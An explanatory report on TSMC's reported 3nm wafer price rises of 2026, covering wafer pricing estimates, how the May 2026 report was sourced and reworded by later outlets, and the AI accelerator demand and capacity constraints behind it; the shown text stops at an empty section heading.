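# TSMC's reported 3nm price rises and the AI demand behind them

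## What is a 3nm wafer, and how is it priced?

In late May 2026 the Taiwanese newspaper Commercial Times reported that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, would raise the price of its 3nm wafers by up to 15% in the second half of the year, and perhaps by another 5% to 10% in 2027. According to TrendForce's English digest of the story, *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026), the newspaper linked the rise to demand for AI chips that exceeds what TSMC can make.

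TSMC does not publish its prices. To see what a 15% price rise might amount to, it helps to know what the company sells, how it sells it, and what outsiders think it charges.

### From wafer to finished product

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by its customers, which include Apple, Nvidia and Amazon. It sells no chips under its own name. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC said it had 534 customers, made 12,682 different products and could produce more than 17 million wafers a year.

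A wafer is a disc of silicon, 300 mm across in all of TSMC's newer factories. Over several months, machines build circuits on it layer by layer. They coat the disc, project a pattern onto the coating with light, etch the pattern into the material underneath, and start again with the next layer. The finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, called dies, which a saw cuts apart.

Specks of dust or slightly misplaced layers ruin some of the dies on a wafer, and the share that work is called the yield. A customer who pays by the wafer also pays for the dies that fail, so the cost of one good chip depends on the wafer price, the die size and the yield.

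Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Will Reportedly Charge $20,000 Per 3nm Wafer* estimates that about 90 AD102 dies, large Nvidia graphics chips of 608 mm², fit on a 5nm wafer at $178 each, which implies a wafer price of about $16,000. Fewer dies fit than the 116 you would get by dividing the wafer's area by the die's, because square dies leave unused space around the wafer's round edge. The $178 figure holds only if every die works. If a fifth of them failed, the remaining 72 would cost $222 each. Roughly 600 phone processors of around 100 mm² would fit on a wafer, which is one reason the same wafer price affects customers so differently.

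A bare die is of little use until it sits in a package, the housing that protects it and connects it to a circuit board. The package for an AI accelerator, a chip built to train or run AI models, is complex. The accelerator requires a lot of data very quickly, so its designers place high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of stacked memory chips, right beside it. TSMC joins the two using CoWoS, which it describes as a service that integrates several processor chips with HBM stacks. In the industry, "advanced packaging" usually means this kind of integration. The packaged accelerator then goes onto a board, and the board into a server.

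The reported rise applies to the wafer alone. Memory, packaging, boards and cooling are separate costs, some of them owed to other companies.

### The 3nm family

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology. The number in its name is a label, and nothing on a 3nm chip has to measure three nanometres. A newer node fits more transistors into the same area, and they run faster or draw less power. TSMC calls 7nm and newer nodes its advanced technologies, or advanced nodes. TSMC (2026) reported in July that these nodes brought in 77% of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026, with 3nm alone bringing in 30%. The 3nm share reached 33% in the third quarter, the largest of any node, according to 张 in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

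TSMC's 3nm process comes between 5nm, which includes its 4nm variants, and 2nm, which entered volume production only in 2025. TSMC says N3E, the main early 3nm variant, offers about 20% more speed than 5nm, over 30% less power and 1.6 times the logic density. It says N2P, a version of 2nm, offers 18% more speed than N3E at the same power, or 36% less power at the same speed, and 1.2 times the logic density. The move to 2nm therefore brings a similar gain in speed to the previous move but a much smaller gain in density, so a customer who pays more for a 2nm wafer does not get proportionally more chips from it.

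TSMC's 3nm family had a poor start. Volume production began in 2022 and the first revenue followed in 2023, from a variant now known as N3B. N3B had yield problems and cost too much for the density it offered, according to *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, an analysis by Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Much of the expense came from extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints the finest layers with very short-wavelength light and uses some of the costliest machines in the factory. N3B could need EUV on up to 25 layers and could require double patterning, in which a layer goes through the EUV machine twice. N3E cut this to at most 19 layers with no double patterning, according to Tom's Hardware's *TMSC's 3nm Update*, and had a better yield. Customers adopted N3E in large numbers once it was ready.

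Later variants build on N3E. N3P is an optical shrink, meaning TSMC prints the same design slightly smaller, so a customer can reuse most of its earlier work. The gains are modest. *TSMC's 3nm update*, from Tom's Hardware, lists 5% more performance at the same leakage, or 5% to 10% less power at the same speed, and 4% more transistors in a given area. The production dates below are from TSMC's website and annual reports, including the 2024 report.

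| Variant | Volume production | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| N3B | 2022 | Up to 25 EUV layers; early yield trouble and high cost |
| N3E | Late 2023 | Up to 19 EUV layers; cheaper, with better yield |
| N3P | Second half of 2024 | Slightly smaller, faster and more frugal N3E |
| N3X | 2025 | Higher clock speeds, at the price of more leakage |
| N3C | Expected in 2026 | Compact cells and a simpler process, to save cost |

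Most of this output went into phones and PCs at first, but AI accelerators have since moved to N3E and N3P in large numbers. "The 3nm price" therefore refers to several prices.

### How TSMC sells a wafer

TSMC negotiates prices separately with each customer, and both sides keep them confidential. *TSMC's 2nm process will reportedly get another price hike*, from Tom's Hardware, points out that the price depends on the volume and the buyer, so some customers pay less per wafer than others. TSMC's standard reply to questions, quoted by Fudzilla, is that it "does not comment on price issues".

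When capacity is short, a customer also needs an allocation, which is a share of the wafers TSMC can make, and some pay in advance to secure one. TSMC's 2024 annual report, in a passage that TechSoda reproduces, calls these payments temporary receipts. The customer pays to retain a specified amount of capacity, and TSMC later refunds the money or credits it against the customer's bills, on terms the two agree. Two customers could therefore pay the same price per wafer but have quite different terms.

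TSMC also raises its prices annually, according to *TSMC Leading Edge Wafer Pricing and Corporate Outlook* (2026) by TechInsights, a firm that takes chips apart and models what they cost to make. TrendForce (2025) reported in December that analysts consulted by the Taiwanese Economic Daily News expected prices for advanced nodes to rise 3% to 10% in 2026, depending on the node. Published wafer prices therefore go out of date quickly, and many articles repeat them without giving their dates.

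The only related number that TSMC publishes every quarter is its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. It was 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so about $32 of every $100 that customers paid went on making the product. The figure covers the whole company, and TechSoda lists several factors besides prices that affect it, including how full the factories are, cost improvements, the mix of products and the exchange rate.

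A new node usually lowers TSMC's margin at first, because the company buys the machines before yield and output catch up. The industry calls this margin dilution. 3nm diluted the margin in 2024, but in January 2026 managers expected 3nm's margin to reach the company average sometime that year, according to the transcript of TSMC's *TSM Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. The company's margin slipped to 66.4% in the third quarter, and Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the fall to growing 2nm shipments. Early dilution from 3nm is therefore a poor explanation for a price rise in late 2026.

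### Estimates of the price

The most often repeated price for a 3nm wafer is $20,000. It dates from November 2022, when DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, cited "industry sources" for 3nm wafer prices "topping US$20,000". Tom's Hardware and others republished the figure. TSMC had not yet booked any 3nm revenue then, and N3E was a year from production. The figure may well have been right, but it came from unnamed sources and applied to the first months of a node that has since changed a good deal.

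SemiAnalysis disagreed with DIGITIMES at the time, citing rumours that N3E would cost about 35% more than 5nm. Based on the $16,000 price for 5nm in the Nvidia example, a 35% premium would make N3E $21,600, while $20,000 is a 25% premium. The difference is small, and both figures were hearsay.

Ben Bajarin, the chief executive of the research firm Creative Strategies, estimated what Apple paid per wafer for its phone processors from the A7 to the A18 Pro. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's wafer pricing now $18,000 for a 3nm wafer* reports his estimates as $5,000 for the 28nm A7 and $18,000 for the 3nm A17 and A18. Most other customers probably pay more, because Apple buys in such large quantities. The Tom's Hardware article on 2nm prices gives a similar 3nm figure, around $18,500, without tying it to a particular customer.

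In October 2025, TechNode (2025), citing the Chinese site Icsmart, put the average price of a 3nm wafer much higher, at $25,000 to $27,000. Yearly increases do not quite explain the gap, since two rises of 3% to 10% would have taken $20,000 to between $21,200 and $24,200 by then.

The high and low estimates for a 3nm wafer are paired with almost the same price for a 2nm wafer, about $30,000. That is over 60% more than a 3nm wafer at $18,500, but only 10% to 20% more than one at $25,000 to $27,000. A customer deciding whether to wait for 3nm or move to 2nm would choose very differently in the two cases.

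TechInsights probably has the best method, a bottom-up estimate that combines a cost model, a database of 300 mm factories, its own technical analysis of chips and TSMC's filings. But it provides the detailed analysis to clients through its own platform, and the figures that circulate publicly are the weaker ones above.

TSMC's accounts allow a rough check of the price. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $40.2 billion. If all of it had come from wafers, the 3nm share of 30% would be $12.1 billion. Commercial Times put 3nm capacity at around 130,000 wafers a month in early 2026 and at 160,000 to 175,000 in the second quarter. Wafers take months to make, so those billed in the second quarter must have been started at a rate between the early-2026 and second-quarter figures. Dividing $12.1 billion by three months of output gives $23,000 a wafer at the highest rate and $31,000 at the lowest.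 Both results are too high, because TSMC also charges for packaging, masks and other services. Assuming these make up 15% of revenue, the range becomes about $19,500 to $26,300.

This calculation relies on a capacity figure from unnamed sources and assumes that the production lines were full. Still, it makes $18,000 look low as an average for 2026, whatever Apple may have paid earlier, and it fits most of the range TechNode gave.

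The average TSMC wafer brought in far less than a 3nm wafer. The company's *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) for the end of 2025 shows shipments of 15.0 million wafers over the year. Its operating income and margin figures imply revenue of about $122.5 billion, or roughly $8,200 a wafer across all nodes.

Published estimates for a 3nm wafer run from $18,000 to $27,000, and the average price in 2026 seems most likely to be in the low to mid $20,000s. A 15% rise would add between $2,700 and $4,050 per wafer, depending on which estimate is right.

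## What was reported in May 2026, and how well is it sourced?

The May report appears to come from a single Commercial Times article, which did not name its sources. TrendForce published an English digest of it on 27 May 2026. The newspaper's sources expected TSMC to raise 3nm prices again, by up to 15% in late 2026, and said only that a further rise of 5% to 10% was possible in 2027.

The price claim in TrendForce's digest comes entirely from Commercial Times. TrendForce is a market research firm, but its news desk works separately from the research team and picks out stories from other outlets, so the digest isn't evidence that TrendForce's analysts checked the figure. The only TrendForce estimate in it is TSMC's share of the global foundry market, 70.4% in the fourth quarter of 2025.

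Daniel Nenni, founder of the chip industry forum SemiWiki, posted a fuller English version there, titled *TSMC's 3nm chip projected a 15% price increase*. The post mentions no newspaper, but its figures and arguments match TrendForce's digest almost point for point. It is clearer about who said what, attributing the price rise itself to "supply chain sources". Makers of custom chips (ASICs) said that the increase reflected a change in the overall balance of supply and demand, not a single customer's rush order. Unnamed market observers added that higher 3nm prices would support TSMC's gross margin while it pays for factories abroad and works on 2nm yields.

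The figure and the reasons for it came from different groups, and neither version attributes anything about prices to TSMC. TrendForce also expressed less certainty, writing that TSMC "is expected to" raise prices, while Nenni's text has "will raise".

Both leave out a good deal that a customer would want to know:

- the price of a wafer in dollars, before or after the rise
- which 3nm variants it applies to
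- the date it takes effect, and whether it covers orders already placed
- which customers would pay the full 15%
- the starting price for the 15%

The starting price matters because TSMC reportedly also raised prices in January 2026. The word "again" suggests that the 15% would come on top of that increase, but neither version states this explicitly.

### How the wording changed

Other outlets soon made the claim sound firmer. GMT8 Press wrote in the headline of *AI chip demand is too hot!* that TSMC was "announcing" a 15% increase. TSMC had announced nothing, and the article itself cited informed sources and gave 15% as the maximum. Wccftech's *TSMC’s CEO Urges Employees To Buy Its Shares* (2026) referred in its headline to the foundry's "15% 3nm Price Hike" and went on to warn that Apple might lose money on its cheapest laptop.

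Some reports dropped the "up to" from the 15% figure. Sha, in *TSMC Is Hiking 3nm Chip Prices Due to AI Demand*, credited Commercial Times and began with "up to 15%", but referred to "this fresh 15% hike" a few paragraphs later. By 11 June, Sina's *台积电3纳米制程考虑涨价15%，月产能仍无法满足AI芯片需求* (2026), relaying the Chinese outlet Jiemian, gave the 3nm increase as 15%, without "up to". It also gave a different reason for the increase, that TSMC was responding to price rises by its suppliers.

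AI Brief (2026) made a more serious change on 1 June, when it wrote that, according to TrendForce, TSMC "has informed customers" to budget for the rise. TrendForce's May digest contains no such statement. The phrase probably comes from reports the previous autumn, when Taiwanese newspapers described TSMC notifying its clients about prices for 2026. AI Brief also mentions a four-year series of increases, which also comes from those reports. Telling customers to budget for a rise would mean TSMC had already decided on one, but the May sources only expected it to do so.

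Unlike some other coverage, SemiMedia's *TSMC may raise 3nm prices* (2026) did not exaggerate. It reported that TSMC was only "considering" an increase and that the 2027 step would follow if demand stayed strong.

These articles most likely repeat a single report and do not confirm each other. TrendForce, Nenni and Sina all give the same range for monthly 3nm capacity in the second quarter, as does a later TechNode item, which credits the Chinese site Icsmart. TSMC does not publish that number, and reporters with separate sources would be unlikely to arrive at the same range.

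### The leaker

English-language coverage of TSMC's prices also cites yeux1122, an account on the South Korean site Naver. MacRumors' *Chipmaker TSMC Reportedly Informs Apple of Further Price Hikes* (2025) describes the account as a "leaker and aggregator", so at least some of its posts repeat other people's reporting. According to MacRumors, yeux1122 wrote in November 2025 that TSMC had begun telling Apple and other large clients about price increases of 8% to 10% from 2026. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Notifies Clients of 8–10% Sub-5nm Hike in 2026* (2025) repeated the claim the next day, citing MacRumors and one other website.

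iClarified's *Apple Chipmaker TSMC to Raise Prices, Affecting Future iPhones and Macs* (2025) credited the same account with a different figure, 3% to 5% a year, and added that it cited sources in Taiwan. Those could have been private contacts or simply Taiwanese newspapers, which had published the 3% to 5% figure a few days earlier. The second seems more likely to me than the first on timing alone, but the coverage does not settle it.

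The link between yeux1122 and the May 2026 report is weaker still. TrendForce, Nenni and Sha do not mention yeux1122 or any other leaker when they describe the report. It is not known whether the account posted about that rise or, if it did, whether it had its own source, so it cannot count as a second source for the 15% figure.

### What the two rises would add up to

The second increase would apply to the already raised price, so the two would compound. A 15% rise followed by a 5% rise would total about 21% (1.15 × 1.05 = 1.2075), and a 15% rise followed by a 10% rise would total about 27% (1.15 × 1.10 = 1.265).

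For a wafer that costs $20,000, a round number within the range of published estimates, a 15% rise would bring the price to $23,000, and the possible 2027 rise would then bring it to between $24,150 and $25,300. The first rise was reported as "up to" 15%, which gives the maximum but not the average. The table shows what the same wafer would cost after smaller increases.

| Rise in late 2026 | No rise in 2027 | 5% in 2027 | 10% in 2027 |
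|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $21,000 | $22,050 | $23,100 |
| 10% | $22,000 | $23,100 | $24,200 |
| 15% | $23,000 | $24,150 | $25,300 |

Every price in the table is consistent with the May report. The highest is about 20% above the lowest, a large difference for a company that buys tens of thousands of wafers a year.

### The reports of autumn 2025

Taiwanese newspapers had already reported a plan for yearly price increases. TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Flags 3–5% Price Hikes for Sub-5nm in 2026* (2025) combines stories from Commercial Times, the Economic Daily News and TechNews. The outlets reported that TSMC had been telling clients since September 2025 that it would raise prices for its 5nm, 4nm, 3nm and 2nm nodes four years in a row from January 2026, by about 3% to 5% on average. Commercial Times added that the yearly increases for 3nm could stay in single digits.

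Other estimates for 2026 were higher, including the 3% to 10% in the Economic Daily News. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly raise quotes on advanced process nodes* cites a DIGITIMES report of increases of up to 10% on 5nm, 4nm and 3nm, depending on the type of chip and how the customer buys. These figures can be consistent with an average increase of under 5% if most customers pay 3% or 4% more and a few pay 10%.

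Unlike that plan, which had one increase a year across four nodes, the May report described a second increase in 2026 and singled out 3nm. A customer whose prices rose 3% to 5% in January and then by the full 15% would end 2026 paying 18% to 21% more than at the end of 2025.

The size of the increases was also new. Four yearly increases of 3% to 5% compound to between 13% and 22% by 2029. The two increases in the May report could exceed that by 2027, even without January's increase. This compares an average with a maximum, so it overstates the difference for a typical customer. It is also unclear whether the 5% to 10% for 2027 would replace the increase already planned for that year or be added to it.

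A price rise on 3nm alone would also make 2nm relatively cheaper. If a 3nm wafer costs $20,000 and a 2nm wafer costs $30,000, the 2nm wafer costs 50% more. After a 15% rise on 3nm, it would cost about 30% more.

### How far to trust the report

TSMC has a policy of not commenting on prices, so reports like this are hard to check. Because it gives much the same answer whether a rumour is right or wrong, its silence in May is not evidence either way.

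The sources were probably in a position to know something, because companies that design custom chips for others have to get quotations from TSMC and need to know next year's wafer price before they can set their own. But each sees only its own quotation. Someone who heard "15%" from a salesperson may be describing an opening offer, or the terms for a small customer with little bargaining power. The newsletter Culpium received conflicting figures when it asked around in June for *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes*, and concluded that the increases might differ by client, node and product.

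Some sources may also benefit from the story. A chip designer can raise its own prices more easily once its customers have read that TSMC is charging more. Investors who hold TSMC shares gain if the market expects higher margins, and Nenni's version of the report was clearly written for them, since it discusses the stock's growing weight in the MSCI Taiwan index and the foreign money this might bring in. The figure may still be right, but these incentives are a reason to suspect that the press published the highest number in circulation.

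Earlier reports on TSMC's prices have disagreed widely. PhoneArena said EE Times had reported that 2nm wafers would cost 50% more than the previous generation, then relayed a newer Taiwanese report of a much smaller increase. By November 2025, TrendForce was describing speculation that 2nm wafers would cost 10% to 20% more than 3nm.

The May claim of a price rise is much easier to believe than the reported size of the rise. Taiwanese newspapers had already reported a plan for yearly increases, and demand for 3nm exceeded supply by every account, so TSMC had little reason to hold its prices down. The 15% figure comes from unnamed sources cited by one newspaper, and the words "up to" make it almost impossible to disprove. If TSMC charged one customer 15% more and everyone else 4% more, the report would still have been correct.

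## Why do AI companies now need so many 3nm wafers?

Until 2025, the main users of 3nm were Apple, for its iPhone and Mac chips, and Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel, mainly for high-end phones and laptops. Most AI accelerators were a generation behind, on 5nm-class processes. In 2026, nearly all the big accelerator families were on 3nm or moving to it, while the phone makers were still using it.

Phone chips are usually among the first made on a new node, partly because they are small. The larger a die is, the more likely it is to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the die's area in cm² and D is the number of defects per cm². If D is 0.2, about 82% of 1 cm² phone processors work but only 30% of 6 cm² accelerators. If D falls to 0.05, the yields rise to 95% and 74%. Real losses are smaller, since designers can switch off the damaged part of a large chip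 and sell the rest. Even so, an accelerator designer gains far more than a phone designer by waiting for a node to mature, and 3nm had matured by the time N3E and N3P were in volume production.

Accelerators also benefit a lot from a newer node's lower power use. A data centre has a limited supply of electricity, so if each chip needs 30% less power for the same work, the owner can run more chips.

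### The AI products on 3nm

Chiam and colleagues went through the accelerator families one by one in March 2026. The table follows their account.

| Product | Company | Process | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | Nvidia | N3P | Production rising through the year |
| TPU v7 | Google | N3E | In production since 2025, with volumes rising sharply |
| TPU v8 | Google | 3nm | Start of the changeover from v7 |
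| Trainium3 | Amazon | N3P | First wafers early in the year, most output in the second half |
| MI350X | AMD | 3nm | Already on the node |
| MI400 | AMD | 3nm and 2nm | Compute dies on 2nm, supporting dies on 3nm |
| MTIA | Meta | 3nm | Much lower volumes |

Nvidia has the largest effect on total 3nm demand. Its previous generation of chips, Blackwell, uses 4NP, a 5nm-class process, while Rubin uses 3nm, so demand for 3nm wafers grows as customers switch to Rubin. Chiam and colleagues expected Blackwell to outsell Rubin throughout 2026, so much of Nvidia's 3nm demand would arrive in 2027.

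Google moved to 3nm before Nvidia or Amazon. It and Broadcom, which helps design the TPU, had v7 in production in 2025. AMD has already moved the most demanding dies in its MI400 to 2nm, which suggests what comes next.

Many of the chips that support an accelerator have also moved to 3nm. Nvidia's Vera, the host processor that feeds data and instructions to Rubin GPUs, uses N3P for all its silicon. Several network chips also use 3nm, including the NVLink 6 switch, which connects GPUs to one another, and Spectrum 6 and Tomahawk 6, which connect larger groups of machines. Each Rubin GPU has 1.6 terabits per second of bandwidth to that wider network, and the optical links that carry the traffic are starting to use 3nm signal processors. Memory uses some 3nm capacity too. In the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive,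 listed HBM base dies, the logic chips at the bottom of the memory stacks, among the uses of 3nm.

### SemiAnalysis's model of demand

Chiam and colleagues combined forecasts like these in a model of who would use TSMC's 3nm wafers. They estimated that AI chips (accelerators, host processors and network chips) would take just under 60% of output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Phone chips and other processors, such as those for PCs, make up most of the rest.

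The 2026 figure is based on TSMC's 3nm lines running full all year and phone makers taking the wafers they had ordered. Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek had ordered those wafers expecting phone sales to grow by a few percent. Chiam and colleagues already doubted that growth in March, when they saw signs that sales would fall by slightly more than 10%.

In their model, 437,000 3nm wafers go into phone chips in 2026. If TSMC averaged 150,000 to 170,000 3nm wafers a month, in line with the capacity figures from Commercial Times, it would make about 1.8 to 2.0 million in the year. Phones would take 21% to 24% of those, and AI would take more than a million. If phone makers cut their orders by 10% and AI companies took all the wafers this freed up, AI's share would rise by only about two percentage points.

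The forecast for 2027 is much bolder. AI's share would rise from 59% to 86%, and everyone else's would fall from 41% to 14%. With no growth in output, phone and PC customers would lose two-thirds of their 3nm wafers in a year. If output grew by 20%, they would still lose almost 60%, while AI's wafers would increase by 75%. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of this shift to phone makers' existing plans to move to 2nm, so not all of those customers would be forced out. A delay to Rubin or to a 2nm phone chip would change the forecast noticeably.

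### What TSMC's accounts show

TSMC publishes each node's share of wafer revenue and breaks down its total revenue by product type, with AI chips included in high-performance computing (HPC). It does not publish how many 3nm wafers go to AI.

| Quarter | Total revenue | 3nm, share of wafer revenue | HPC, share of revenue | Smartphones, share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $33.1 billion | 23% | 57% | 30% |
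| Q4 2025 | $33.7 billion | 28% | 55% | 32% |
| Q1 2026 | $35.9 billion | 25% | 61% | 26% |
| Q2 2026 | $40.2 billion | 30% | 66% | 22% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.7 billion | 33% | 68% | 21% |

The 2025 figures come from TSMC's *Quarterly Management Report* (2025) and its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The 2026 figures come from the April call, TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), and a Chinese transcript of the October call by 张 (2026), in *台积电法说会*.

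3nm's share of TSMC's wafer revenue jumped at the end of 2025 and fell back at the start of 2026, as did smartphones' share of revenue. Apple launches its phones in the autumn, and TSMC had begun to book revenue from the A19 and M5 chips in the third quarter of 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC posts record quarter results*. Comparing the same quarter each year removes most of this seasonal effect. 3nm made up 6% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2023 (TSMC, 2023) and 20% a year later (TSMC, 2024). The share then rose by three percentage points in the year to 2025 and by ten in the year to 2026.

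Because TSMC's total revenue also grew by 41% in that last year, revenue from 3nm roughly doubled.

TSMC's results for the second quarter of 2026 are probably the best evidence that AI increased demand for 3nm wafers. Revenue from 3nm rose by about a third from the previous quarter, while revenue from high-performance computing (HPC) rose by 20%. Smartphone revenue fell by 4%, so phones are very unlikely to have caused the increase.

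The accounts also give a rough upper limit on phones' share of 3nm revenue. In the third quarter of 2026, smartphones brought in about $9.8 billion across all nodes. If wafers made up 85% of TSMC's revenue, 3nm wafers brought in about $13.1 billion. So even if every phone chip had been on 3nm, other products would have accounted for a quarter of the node's revenue. Some phone chips were on 2nm by then, and if phones used all the 2nm wafers, worth about $3.2 billion, other products would have made up at least half of 3nm revenue. SemiAnalysis's figure of just under 60% for AI is compatible with this, but so are figures well above and below it.

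### Why revenue is only indirect evidence

HPC is a much wider category than AI. It includes PC processors, ordinary servers and network equipment, and Tom's Hardware calls it "broad and somewhat ambiguous". In January, TSMC put AI accelerators at a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. HPC was 58%, so accelerators made up about a third of HPC revenue.

TSMC's accelerator figure is narrower than SemiAnalysis's AI category. It covers GPUs, custom chips and HBM controllers for data centres, but no CPUs. Wei explained in April that TSMC cannot tell a CPU for an AI server from one for a conventional server. So a Vera CPU would count as AI in SemiAnalysis's model but not in TSMC's accelerator revenue.

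HPC revenue also comes from several nodes. Nvidia was still selling many Blackwell chips in 2026, and those are made on a 5nm-class process, so part of the rise in HPC revenue did not come from 3nm.

Revenue shares also depend on prices, not just on the number of wafers sold. If TSMC charged 5% more for 3nm and sold the same number of wafers, a 30% share of wafer revenue would become 31%. TSMC reportedly did raise prices in January. The HPC share also includes revenue from packaging, which made up slightly over 10% of total revenue in 2025 and which accelerators need more than most chips do. HPC's share of revenue is therefore likely to overstate its share of wafers.

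None of these effects is large enough to explain a doubling of 3nm revenue, but they make it impossible to calculate AI's share of the wafers to within a few percentage points. The SemiAnalysis model still gives the best public estimate of that share that I know of.

### Agents need ordinary processors too

A chatbot answering a question runs mostly on an accelerator. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task in many steps, also has to run programs, search files, query databases and check the results. Those steps run mostly on CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in any server. If there are too few CPUs, expensive accelerators sit idle until those steps finish.

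In March, Chiam and colleagues attributed growing demand for CPUs to data preparation, task coordination and reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns by trial and error. They expected the number of CPUs per GPU to rise gradually. In July, TSMC told investors that agents were causing a "resurgence in the role of CPUs" in AI data centres, on top of the demand for accelerators. By October, demand for these CPUs far exceeded what the industry could supply, according to the headline of 东方财富网's *台积电：预计Q4需求持续强劲 AI智能体的CPU需求远超目前供应能力* (2026).

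Wei said in July that CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators were all using the same kind of leading-edge technology, so a shift in spending from GPUs to CPUs would ease demand for 3nm wafers much less than one might expect. Not every server CPU uses 3nm, however, and TSMC has not published how many do.

### Why custom chips add to the demand

Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium can do many of the jobs that Nvidia's GPUs do, usually at a lower cost to their owners. In 2026 these chips mostly added to the total number in demand instead of replacing GPUs, because cloud providers could not get enough of either kind.

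Chiam and colleagues found that GPU rental prices were still rising in March, even for Nvidia's Hopper chips, which were almost two generations old. They asked every small cloud company they knew for a modest cluster, but other customers had already reserved everything. Google's expected capital spending for 2026 had roughly doubled, although Google has its own accelerator, the TPU. Some TPUs were also for outside customers such as Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

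A cloud provider that is short of computing power uses its custom chips and still buys all the GPUs it can. Once Nvidia has moved to Rubin, a provider that replaces a GPU with a TPU or a Trainium will be replacing one 3nm chip with another, so TSMC will get an order for 3nm wafers either way. Custom chips would start to compete seriously with GPUs if computing power stopped being scarce.

### How TSMC divides the wafers

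TSMC's Wei said in April that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers." But Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis call TSMC a "kingmaker" and write that it is giving AI customers clear priority over consumer electronics when it allocates wafers.

TSMC's capacity planning may explain how both descriptions came about. Customers start working with TSMC at least two to three years before they need the wafers, and give it demand forecasts. TSMC compares these with its own estimate of the market and lowers them, because Wei believes their total is too high. It also talks to the cloud providers that will buy the finished chips, some of which ask it for capacity directly, and checks whether their data centres are being built. Even if TSMC has no rule favouring AI companies, one with several years of commitments from cloud providers will have a stronger case for more wafers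 than a phone maker in a market that barely grows.

Chiam and colleagues add that AI chips sell for more because their dies are larger and their packaging is more complex. I find die size unconvincing as a reason, since TSMC earns no more from a wafer of large dies than from an equally priced wafer of small ones. Packaging is a better reason because TSMC charges for it separately.

TSMC has some say in the mix of chips it makes, so order size alone does not determine how it allocates wafers. Wei said in July that the company was working with customers to keep CPUs, GPUs and custom accelerators in balance. This makes sense because a GPU needs a host processor.

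So far, most of TSMC's growth has come from AI. Its smartphone revenue was about $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $9.8 billion a year later. Over the same period, HPC revenue rose from about $18.9 billion to $31.8 billion, which was about 95% of the company's total increase. Phone makers' spending on 3nm probably fell, because part of the $9.8 billion was for 2nm chips. Some phone makers had always planned to move to 2nm, but Chiam and colleagues think the shortage of 3nm wafers made them move sooner. A phone maker that can't get enough 3nm wafers and isn't ready for 2nm has to keep selling its older chips for longer.

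### Why weak phone sales free capacity

Phone chips and AI accelerators made on the 3nm family can share production lines. If a phone maker cancels an order before TSMC has started the wafers, TSMC can start accelerator wafers instead. This requires no new building and few new machines, so it is one of the quickest ways to get more AI chips.

AI demand helps cause such cancellations. HBM takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and memory makers have been giving it most of their new capacity, so ordinary memory has become scarce and expensive. Phones then cost more to make, their prices rise, and fewer people buy them, so phone makers need fewer processors.

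Chiam and colleagues estimated that moving a quarter of the phone industry's 3nm wafers in 2026 to AI would be enough for about 0.7 million more Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million more TPU v7s. They called this an extreme case. Those chips would also need HBM and advanced packaging, which were in short supply too.

The number of wafers actually freed up by weaker phone sales was probably much smaller, because a fall in sales hits cheap phones hardest, and those rarely contain a 3nm chip. Wei said in January that higher memory prices would have no impact on TSMC, because its customers mostly made high-end phones. By April he saw a slightly weaker market for phones and PCs, but high-end phones were still doing better. TSMC's smartphone revenue fell by 11% in the first quarter and 4% in the second, partly for seasonal reasons, and then rose by 10% in the third, according to 张.

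The capacity that phones gave up was not enough to meet demand. In July an analyst asked whether demand for 3nm and newer nodes exceeded supply by more than 30% to 50%. Wei would not give a number but said the gap was "very big". 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reported that in October he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their forecasts while TSMC expanded. But according to 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, even with more 3nm factories on the way.

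## Why can TSMC not quickly make more 3nm wafers?

TSMC had nearly 20 factories under construction in October 2026, 郑 reported, but only two new 3nm factories will start production before 2028. Wei says a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up. On that schedule, TSMC must have decided in 2023 or earlier to build any factory running at full output in 2026.

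### From an empty site to full output

A factory needs land, permits, water and electricity before construction can start. These can be arranged quickly where the local government has prepared. *台積電宣布臺南蓋3奈米新廠 南市府積極協助建廠行政程序* (莊, 2026) reports that TSMC's construction team visited the mayor of Tainan at the end of 2025 about a site for a 2nm factory. The city, which had been working on land, water and power for the industry for years, promised the land within three months, and the two sides signed a contract for its use in June 2026. Wei told investors in January that he worried about whether Taiwan would have enough electricity for TSMC to expand there.

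The most demanding part of the building is the cleanroom, a hall with filtered air and tightly controlled temperature and vibration. Builders have to finish it before the production machines, known as tools, can go in.

Engineers then install the tools and qualify them by running test wafers and adjusting each tool until the new line makes chips as good as those from existing lines. A wafer takes months to pass through a factory, so each full round of testing takes months too. TSMC said in January 2026 that the building for its second Arizona factory was complete, and it expects volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, about a year and a half later. TSMC has already moved that date up from 2028, according to Focus Taiwan.

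After a factory starts volume production, TSMC still has to add tools and improve the yield, so one that starts in early 2027 may not reach full output until 2028 or 2029.

### Which step is the bottleneck?

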